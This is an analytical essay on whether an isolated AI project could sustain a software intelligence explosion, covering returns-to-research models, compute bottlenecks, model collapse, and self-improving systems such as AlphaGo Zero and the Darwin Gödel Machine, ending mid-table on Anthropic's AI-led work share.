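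Even if Henrich is right, his mechanism for losing skills barely applies to software. A computer can copy a program exactly, so α is close to zero, and the formula then predicts no loss however small the group is. With α at zero, a million learners improve only about twice as fast as a thousand, because the rate of improvement grows with the logarithm of the group's size. An AI that could learn in nine days what people learn in a 25-year generation would easily make up that difference, provided it didn't have to wait for slow experiments.

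But exact copying can also reduce β. If a thousand copies of an AI all approach a problem in the same way, they may find no more than one copy would, and the formula gives no progress when β is zero. Mainland Australians could get new ideas from their neighbours, but an isolated project would have to produce that variety itself. It could, for example, train its copies on different material or set them different problems, and it would need a way to tell which of their ideas were improvements.

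## Could a project with a fixed stock of computers keep accelerating?

Suppose the AI in a sealed facility can do all the research that its engineers used to do, but the project can't get any more chips. The AI could still improve its own software, which would let the same chips run more copies of it, and those copies could improve the software further. If progress keeps speeding up in this way, researchers call it a software intelligence explosion. It is the closest modern counterpart to Bostrom's isolated project, because the hardware stays fixed and only the software improves.

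A project with fixed hardware differs from an isolated one because it could still read other people's new papers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, hold hardware constant to find out whether better software would be enough by itself, though they expect AI companies to keep adding hardware. Still, fixed hardware is a severe restriction. *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, a simulation from Forethought, which also published Eth and Davidson's report, assumes that half of recent AI progress came from more computing power. If so, software would have to improve twice as fast as before just to maintain the old pace of progress.

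### The research equation

Most of these models use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ · E^λ · A^(1 − β)

A is the level of the software, E is research effort and δ is a constant. We can measure A by how many AI researchers a given set of computers can run. If a new system is cleverer instead of cheaper to run, Eth and Davidson count it as a doubling of A when it adds as much research as doubling the number of copies would. The exponent λ is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that a given effort produces.

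Once AI does all the research on fixed hardware, E rises in proportion to A. Software's growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is greater than β. Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or r, and the condition for an explosion is r > 1. If nobody duplicates any work, r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the research done since the field began).

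Suppose r is 1.2 and the AIs duplicate none of each other's work. Software then doubles each time cumulative effort grows by a factor of 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers do it, so it takes 1.78/2 = 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.7, the factor is 2^(1/0.7) = 2.69, and each doubling takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long as the last. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes one month.

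| Doubling | r = 1.2 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.89 | 1.35 |
| 5th | 0.63 | 3.3 |
| 10th | 0.35 | 14.5 |
| All ten together | 6.3 | 53 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At r = 1.2, growth becomes infinite after about nine months, though physical limits would lower r before then. At r = 0.7, progress never stops but keeps slowing down.

In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance is constant when r is 1, falls when r is higher and rises when r is lower. At r = 0.5, recalcitrance rises in proportion to the system's level, which is Benthall's case of linear growth. Bostrom's example with the 18-month doubling time is more favourable than any of these, because ideas never get harder to find in it.

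In this model, isolation affects how long the first doubling takes but doesn't change r. Suppose the whole field has done 100,000 researcher-years of work when a project seals itself off. At r = 1.2, the project has to do another 78,000 alone to double its software. This would take 78 years with 1,000 researchers, or about four weeks with enough chips to run a million AI researchers. At a given r, the number of chips could therefore determine whether a project starts quickly or hardly starts at all.

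Humanity as a whole arguably accelerated without any outside help. According to Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, the human population took 1,100 years to double from its level in the year 0, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, and the extra food supported more people. Population growth has slowed since the 1960s, so even an acceleration that lasts for centuries can end.

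### Estimates of r

We can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected several estimates, mostly from the research group Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
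| Programs that solve logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant to advanced AI. Its estimate runs from 0.8 to 2.4 (5th to 95th percentile), so even this field could be on either side of the threshold. The last figure is very rough and comes from comparing efficiency gains of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

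Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what the estimates leave out. They thought r might be up to twice as high because developers also improve models after training, and perhaps twice as high again because new systems can do things that old ones couldn't. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They cut it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed hardware, because researchers made the measured progress while their computing power was growing. With some reluctance, they put the probability of a software explosion under these conditions at 30% to 60%.

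These adjustments affect the answer more than the data do. If we start with 1.4 for image recognition and apply only the halving for fixed hardware, r is 0.7 and progress slows. If we apply only the two increases, r is 5.6. Nobody has measured r in a project where AI does all the research and the hardware stays the same.

### Experiments need computers

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. A project with a million researchers could still make little progress if they all had to wait for the same chips.

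Whether the project can keep accelerating depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one input rises by 1% relative to another, a company that minimizes its costs will cut its use of the first relative to the second by about σ%. When σ is near 0, a company needs the inputs in nearly fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other.

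The usual formula, with computing power K and research labour L equally important, is:

E = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Suppose K and L are both 1, so research effort is 1 as well. If the project then gets 100 times as much labour and no more computing power, the outcome depends heavily on σ:

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with endless labour |
|---|---|---|
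| Near 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | 30 | None |

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research from changes in the relative prices of computing power and labour. Their two models gave opposite answers. In the baseline model, computing power and labour are strong substitutes, so fixed hardware need not prevent an intelligence explosion. In the alternative model, σ is about 0 and extra AI researchers achieve very little.

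The answers differ because the alternative model accounts for the growing size of experiments on state-of-the-art systems. If a company gets ten times as much computing power, but a state-of-the-art experiment also needs ten times as much, the company can run no more of these experiments than before. This counts as a tenfold increase in the baseline model but as no increase in the alternative model. Which model is better depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

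Eth and Davidson think small experiments can often show how larger systems will behave. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI systems doing the research could find bugs before running an experiment and stop it as soon as the result was clear. But Eth and Davidson concede that small experiments may become less informative as the best systems get further ahead of the ones being tested.

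In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a company with the same computing power as today's companies but fewer and slower researchers. They argue that if we expect this company to make much less progress, we should expect a company with many fast AI researchers to make much more. This counts against the view that only computing power matters, but the gain from extra researchers could be much smaller than the loss from having too few. With σ at 0.5 in the formula above, cutting labour to a tenth slows research by a factor of 5.5, while increasing it tenfold speeds research up by a factor of only 1.8.

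Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider the middle case, where σ is 1, and give computing power about two-thirds of the weight in research. They use annual growth rates of about 1.1 for software, 1.3 for research computing power and 0.85 for research labour. The weighted growth of the inputs is then 1.15, which makes r about 0.96. If the hardware is fixed and only labour grows, r falls to a third of this, or 0.32, and each doubling takes more than four times as long as the last. A project with these returns would stall almost at once. If better software also made every experiment need proportionately less computing power, r would stay at 0.96, which is still below 1, and the project would slow down very gradually.

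Training also takes time, and the largest models take months. A project could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten each training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the previous one, an unlimited number of runs would fit into 20 months. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

A fixed stock of computers could also limit which discoveries are useful. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is computing power for training and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further adds nothing without more computers. They cite evidence that recent algorithmic progress has been faster for large training runs than for small ones. But researchers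 may have concentrated on methods for large computers only because they expected to have larger computers. A project that knew it would never get more computers could look for other methods.

### When people still do some of the research

Most of these calculations assume that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption but keeps both the human staff and the hardware fixed, so its model resembles a sealed facility even more closely.

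In his model, AI can improve in efficiency, doing more work per unit of computing power, or in capability, doing more kinds of research task. An explosion needs both. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit progress, and if only capability improves, the project has to spread the same computing power over more and more tasks. Each kind of improvement has its own version of r, and whether growth speeds up depends on the lower one.

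Tadepalli estimates the returns at 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that drew the uncertain inputs at random, an explosion happened 49% of the time. The rate ranged from zero in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% in the fifth with the fastest. Sources disagree about the speed of efficiency progress by a factor of ten, so the 49% mostly reflects uncertainty about that speed. The model also leaves out the computing power that AI researchers need for experiments, counting only the computing power that runs them. If experiments are a bottleneck, 49% is too high for a project with fixed hardware.

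### Loops that run through the economy

A company that sells its AI can speed up its progress by spending the revenue on more chips, which an isolated project can't do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues, distinguishes a core loop from economic loops. In the core loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. In the economic loops, more capable AI raises output, which pays for more computing power and data. Output can mean a whole economy's production or one company's revenue.

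They measure the strength of each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%:

| Symbol | When this rises by 1% | this rises by the stated percentage |
|---|---|---|
| a | AI capability | Speed of algorithmic research |
| b | Efficiency of algorithms | AI capability |
| s | Efficiency of algorithms | Speed of algorithmic research, apart from AI's help |
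| y | AI capability | Output |
| m | Training computing power and data | AI capability |
| q | Computing power for research | Speed of algorithmic research |

With these symbols, their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration is:

ab/(1 − s) + ym + byq/(1 − s) > 1

The term ab/(1 − s) is the core loop. The term ym covers output that pays for training and data, and the last term covers output that pays for experiments and for running AI researchers. (The formula applies when s and ym are each below 1, since otherwise a single loop would be enough.)

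If a project sells nothing, y is zero and both economic terms vanish. They also vanish if the project earns money but can't buy anything with it, because the formula assumes that computing power and data grow in line with output. Only the core loop is left:

ab/(1 − s) > 1

Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.8, s is 0.2, y is 0.5, m is 0.6 and q is 0.5. The core loop contributes 0.5 and the economic loops contribute 0.3 and 0.25. The total is 1.05, so a connected company accelerates. An isolated project with the same AI and the same researchers has only the core loop's 0.5, so its progress slows. It could keep some of the economic loops if it had its own chip factory or produced its own data, since those loops would then run inside the project.

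Cunningham and colleagues estimated the strength of the core loop alone, so their figures are more relevant to an isolated project. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so each 1% of extra effort eventually yields 1% better algorithms. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, each extra point must therefore raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, which is their 15% threshold.

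Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close AI is to a self-sustaining loop using a survey in which engineers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported that AI made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when the benefit was probably close to zero, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point. The researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so they conclude that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

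This conclusion depends on the assumed speed of algorithmic progress. According to a 2026 estimate, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If we use that figure and keep the others unchanged, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, so the 9% is enough. But all these growth rates come from companies whose computing power was growing quickly, so they may be too high for a project with a fixed stock of computers.

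Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill were similarly cautious in a note on the paper for METR, the AI evaluation organisation where they work. They called the calibration "very loose" and described it as a first draft. They didn't find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Software with the rest of the economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors. Progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, growth becomes infinite within six years when AI does all software research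 and 5% of the work in other sectors. Bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over further tasks quickly enough.

The six-year figure is for the whole network, so it is not a forecast for software alone. Without the other sectors, software would need an r above 1 to keep accelerating. Removing its links to them could only weaken the feedback or leave it unchanged, as with Burtsev's laboratories.

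The missing sectors could matter a great deal to an isolated project, because research on chips seems to have had higher returns than research on software. Eth and Davidson cite an estimate that r was about 5 for graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, between 2006 and 2022. They warn that this may be too high, since some of the gains came from manufacturing experience and large-scale production instead of research. Even half that estimate would exceed the top of their range for software on fixed hardware.

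### A large speed-up when r is below 1

Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because the project's workforce may jump in size when AI first takes over all the research. Forethought's simulation, for example, replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. This jump doesn't depend on r, which only determines whether progress then speeds up or slows down.

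Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so the software becomes about 30 times better in roughly 300 days. They think this is comparable to the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from more hardware. The following year would bring only about two more doublings.

In *Speed-up calculator*, Davidson credits Ryan Greenblatt with pointing out that automation would speed up progress even without an explosion. In a note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Greenblatt calculated that with r at 0.7 and no growth in computing power, there would be about 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation. He thought this was somewhat too high because the calculation treated AI as going straight from no help to doing everything, when earlier AI systems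 would already have made some of the easy discoveries. Allowing for this reduced the figure to around 2.5 years.

Davidson's calculator gives a lasting speed-up instead. His best guess is that automation would make software progress 3.3 times as fast and AI progress as a whole 2.1 times as fast. The calculator assumes that computing power keeps growing at a constant rate, and the feedback from better software multiplies the effect of that growth by 1/(1 − r). In an isolated project, computing power doesn't grow, so there is no growth to multiply. The project would get the initial burst but not the lasting speed-up, unless the AI used the burst to find a kind of research with a higher r.

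## Have AI systems improved themselves without outside help?

A few AI systems have improved for hours or days without new input from outside. All of them were given a great deal at the start, and nobody has shown that any of them can keep improving at an increasing rate. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, asked whether recursive self-improvement could happen in an isolated system or would need contact with the internet, people or other AIs. At the time he knew of no working example of either kind. Researchers have since built systems that allow a partial answer, if we separate what each one had at the start of its run from what reached it later.

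### A program that taught itself Go

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that Yudkowsky cited in his reply to Chollet. The program studied no human games and began by playing almost at random against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a search program uses these outputs to explore likely continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network would choose alone. Training then adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search chose, and its estimate of the winner towards the actual result. The improved network guides the search in the next games, so the search finds better moves again.

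AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. It played that match on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while the older program used 48. A larger version trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

If we count from the start of the run, O_world was about zero, and the program did almost all the work. But it improved only at Go. It couldn't change its search program or its training method, so its progress depended throughout on a procedure that people had designed.

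DeepMind's paper claimed that AlphaGo Zero started as a blank slate and mastered Go "without human knowledge". Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called this overstated. The programmers had built in the rules, the board layout and the tree search. They had also chosen a type of network that recognises the same pattern anywhere on the board, and added a method that exploits the fact that a Go position can be rotated or reflected. Ten of the paper's seventeen authors had worked on the original AlphaGo. DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in, and Marcus infers that it could not have reached the same level at Go. He only suspects that DeepMind tried that system on Go, so his inference is plausible but untested.

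DeepMind's later program MuZero matched its predecessor at Go although its search had no access to the rules, which suggests that some of the items on Marcus's list were dispensable. MuZero still needed a simulator that reported who had won, and this feedback is probably the most important part of the endowment for an isolated system. AlphaGo Zero had an unlimited supply of reliable feedback because it could determine the winner of every game without outside help. A sealed project to develop medicines would have no equivalent source of feedback.

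### What "zero data" leaves out

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applies a similar method to a language model. The model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then tries to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two. If the program doubles a number and adds one, for example, the model might have to find the input that gives 7. The computer checks the answer by running the code. Training rewards the model for correct answers and for setting problems that it can solve only some of the time.

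This training uses no human-written problems or answers, so the method's designers describe it as using zero data. However, the algorithm starts with a pretrained language model, which has already learned from an enormous amount of human text and code. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines the zero-data approach as one that starts from "nothing but a base model". People also chose the three kinds of problem and supplied the programming language and the reward formula.

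AlphaGo Zero could start with a random network because even random moves eventually produce a winner. A random language model would produce gibberish that no computer could run, so it would have nothing to learn from. The gains also increased with model size, as models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters improved by an average of 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points in tests of coding and mathematics. The larger models were already better at the start, so the abilities a model started with also affected how much it improved.

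### Models that learn from their own writing

AlphaGo Zero and Absolute Zero both learned from their own output, but something other than the model checked it. Without such a check, learning from its own output can make a model worse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) cites evidence that language models often fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes perform worse after revising it. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement has been strongest in systems with the most reliable checks, such as programs that verify proofs.

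The best-known failure is model collapse, in which each new model trains on the output of the one before and the quality declines. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. Given a passage about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But quality declined only slightly when the researchers kept a tenth of the original data in each round.

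Keeping the original data helps so much because errors otherwise build up from one model to the next. Suppose a model estimates people's average height from 100 real measurements, with an expected squared error of V. It then generates 100 measurements centred on its estimate, and the next model uses only those. The second model inherits the first model's error and adds a new one of the same size, so the kth model's expected squared error is kV.

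Now suppose every model keeps all the earlier data. The kth batch is only 1/k of the total, so its random error moves the average only 1/k as far and adds V/k² to the expected squared error. The total after k generations is:

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

This never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times V. The last column of the table shows the result when each generation adds 100 new real measurements instead.

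| Generation | Original data replaced | Original data kept | New real data added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V | V | V |
| 10 | 10V | 1.55V | 0.1V |
| 100 | 100V | 1.63V | 0.01V |

By the hundredth generation, the real measurements are only 1% of the data in the middle column, but they still keep the error from growing much. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues derived the same limit for linear regression, a standard statistical method, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). They also found that accumulating data prevented collapse in models that generated text, images and molecular structures.

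Zhang, Yuan and Zhang report a more pessimistic result, that even a tiny fraction of artificial data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. The two findings are compatible, because the error in the middle column stays limited but never falls below V, however much data the models generate.

An isolated project should therefore keep its original library and train each new system on it. If it trained each system only on its predecessor's writing, it would gradually lose the library's knowledge. To go beyond what the library contains, the project also needs a source of new information, such as experiments, or a way to tell which of its systems' ideas are correct.

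*The Last Remote Sensing Model Built by Humans?* (2026) describes a satellite-image project that kept its real data and had a reliable check on each new model. An AI agent started with six labelled images and 4,194 unlabelled ones. It trained a model on the six, used that model to label the rest, and trained a new model on the result. It repeated this for eight generations, and the score rose every time, from 56.7 to 61.9. The final model scored nine points higher than the agent's best model trained on the six images alone. The images were real throughout, and only the labels came from earlier models. A sealed program scored each model, so the agent could build on the best one. The agent never saw how the scoring worked, but every score gave it a little more information about the right answers.

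### An agent that rewrites its own code

Running a program also shows whether an AI's changes to its own code have worked. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that modifies itself. The agent consists of a fixed language model and the code around it, which supplies the model's instructions and tools. The name refers to an earlier theoretical design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change instead:

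1. The researchers test one simple agent on a set of programming tasks and place it in an archive.
2. The DGM chooses an agent from the archive as a parent. It favours agents that score well and have few working descendants.
3. A second language model, OpenAI's o1, reads a record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
4. The parent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
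5. The DGM tests the new agent, first on ten tasks and then on more if it does well. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive.
6. The process returns to the second step, for 80 rounds in all.

The chance of choosing a parent that solves a fraction α of its tasks and has n working descendants is proportional to:

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four descendants gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has no descendants gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to choose the weaker agent. This lets it return to ideas that looked poor at first. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

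The researchers used two benchmarks, SWE-bench, which consists of problems from real software projects, and Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages. They also ran versions of the DGM with parts removed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full DGM | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
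| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

On the whole of Polyglot, the full DGM's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The third row shows how much self-modification matters. In this version, the starting agent writes every change, so later agents still improve but never use their improvements to make the next change. The score on SWE-bench rises by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full DGM. The full DGM's agents also seem to have become better at modifying code, since 51% of the new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent wrote them all.

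The comparison has weaknesses. The full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and the reduced versions about $10,000 each, so the full DGM had more resources. On Polyglot, a ten-point difference is only five tasks. But three full runs on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The DGM's starting resources included the language models, the tests that people had written for each task, and a stored copy of common software packages. Its agents had no internet access through their command tool. But the language models ran on other companies' computers, so the DGM depended on continuing outside support, though it didn't need the models to keep improving. A project with its own copies of the models could in principle have obtained the same result in isolation.

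People also wrote the instructions that o1 followed, and o1 could see the official tests for the failed task. The DGM could not change those instructions or the rule for choosing parent agents. Its researchers stopped the SWE-bench run after about two weeks, when its best agent still scored below the best commercial ones. They don't know whether it would have caught up with more time.

### Compared with a newer model

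The researchers also put different language models into the original and the self-modified code. This allows us to compare the DGM's gain with the gain from a model that another company had improved in the meantime. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from Anthropic, was newer than either of the models used in these tests during the runs:

| Benchmark and model | Original code | Self-modified code |
|---|---|---|
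| SWE-bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the run) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, o3-mini (used in the run) | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

On SWE-bench, the new model helped only when it ran with the self-modified code, where it added 9.5 points. This may be because the original editing tool could only replace whole files, and the DGM had added more precise editing. An isolated project would have kept the 30 points from self-modification but missed the 9.5 from the new model.

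On Polyglot, changing the model raised the score by 21.4 points, while self-modification raised it by 16.5. With the new model in place, the self-modified code added only 1.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes in the Polyglot run, but the agent was tested with the weaker o3-mini. With the original code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 32.0%, which is higher than the self-modified agent's score with o3-mini.

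The new model and the new code therefore reinforced each other on one benchmark, but their benefits largely overlapped on the other. Neither benchmark shows how much self-modification helps in general.

### Getting better at improving

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed one of the DGM's restrictions by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that decides what to change next. Some of the agents gave themselves a long-term memory and a system for tracking which changes had worked.

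To test whether this made them better at improving, the researchers gave agents that had practised reviewing papers and training simulated robots a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The improvement procedure stayed fixed during the test. After 50 rounds, the median score was 0 with the original procedure and 0.63 with the practised one. Transferring only the improvement procedure gave 0.62, and transferring only the code for doing tasks gave 0.10. The agents had evidently learned something general about how to improve, although part of the gap arose because the starting agent failed to put its answers in the required format.

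The advantage shrank over a longer run in which the agents could keep rewriting their procedures. After 200 rounds, those that started with the practised procedure reached 0.64 and those that started from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. This looks more like a head start than a permanently faster rate of improvement, though the gap may also have narrowed because high scores are harder to raise. The researchers say they haven't established self-accelerating improvement. The agents used fixed language models, and people chose the tasks and the scoring method.

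Other 2026 systems don't show clear acceleration either. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent called AIDE² spent eight days rewriting itself. It accepted seven of 99 proposed changes, and its grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of a human-built version. The accepted changes came 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 attempts apart, which gives no clear sign that each success made the next one easier. In *The Trinity* (2026), the first of four rounds brought the largest gain, though the later ones still helped.

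Yampolskiy describes an extreme case of diminishing returns. A program that makes other programs faster can also process its own code. It might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and soon it would make no further changes. The program needs no outside help, but it stops improving because it can make only one kind of improvement.

### Changing the model itself

Most self-improving systems have changed what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, tools and code. Absolute Zero changed the model itself, but through a training procedure that people had fixed in advance. In several 2026 systems, an AI has more control over how the model changes. In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a separate AI agent updated both a model and its surrounding code. Updating both worked better than changing the code alone on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

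*RSI-Env* (2026) reports that an AI agent improved itself twice in a row. The agent, which initially scored 82% on a test of factual questions, rewrote its own code and reached 85%. The improved agent then wrote 48 training examples and trained its model on them, which raised the score to 88%. Two steps are too few to show a trend, and gains on one test sometimes came with losses on others.

Stored human knowledge can guide such changes too. ASI-Evolve, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, designs and tests new model components. According to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*, one of the system's designs improved a test score by 0.97 points, compared with 0.34 for a human design. But the system draws on a collection of human research knowledge in every round, and one of its developers said people always propose the initial purpose and core ideas.

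*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes the experiment closest to an isolated project. Researchers at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and five other universities gave an openly available model access to its own 27 billion weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and to graded answers on practice mathematics problems. The model had to work out which weights to change without the usual training methods. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports that the model had no internet access, could test itself up to 20 times per session, and ran on one graphics chip for a few hours.

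In the eight sessions that used this procedure, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 new problems. The other two raised it by 4.0 and 0.5 points, and the smaller gain wasn't statistically significant. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves. The work had not been peer-reviewed when the newspaper reported it, and the newspaper found no independent replication.

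The model improved its own weights during a session, with nothing from outside except its maker's preparations. But each session started from the original weights, so an improved model never made the next improvement. Bostrom's feedback requires that recursion. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a design that includes it, without help from a stronger model. If an edited model solves more test problems, the system keeps the edit, and the edited model writes the next one.

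None of these systems improved its own hardware. The computer scientist Peter Bentley, quoted in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, thinks a system must be able to improve its hardware as well as its software to count as recursively self-improving. His definition is stricter than the usual one, which a software intelligence explosion would satisfy.

Help from a stronger AI can make a large difference. The Rio Times describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-6 Astra, a much larger model from OpenAI, edited 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. This gain of 40 points was about six times the best gain of the model that edited itself. The ratio doesn't measure the value of outside help, because the experiments used different models and tests, and a model that starts at 7.9% has more room to improve.

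## How much of a present-day AI company's progress comes from outside it?

No AI company publishes the share of its progress that comes from outside. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It suggests that Anthropic would lose something like 40% of its present pace if its staff had to work without AI. Losing the supply of new chips might slow it more, because growth in computing power accounted for most of the improvement in the best models up to early 2025, and Anthropic relies on other companies for its chips.

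### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. Claude's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs. The 80% figure counts lines merged to production that the company can trace to Claude. People wrote less than the remaining 20%, because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. Anthropic's leaders have publicly cited figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

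In September, Anthropic introduced an index that covers research as well as code. It rates tasks from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI "collaborates" by doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4, it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic derived these figures from Slack messages and other internal records.

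In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Using the company's own data, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with an older model, their estimate was half that.

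### Why 26% of the tasks is not 26% of the progress

Suppose the 26% of work that Claude leads became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before. A project that used to take 100 days would take 74, so the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35. The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

p is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. At AL4 a person still supervises, so the work isn't instantaneous. If supervision took a fifth of the time the whole task used to take, s would be 5 and the overall speed-up would be only 1.26.

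But Claude also helps with work that it doesn't lead. If we take the share at AL3 or above to be 90%, another 64% of the work is at AL3, and the total depends heavily on how much faster that part has become:

| Work Claude leads (26%) | Work at AL3 (64%) | Everything else (10%) | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
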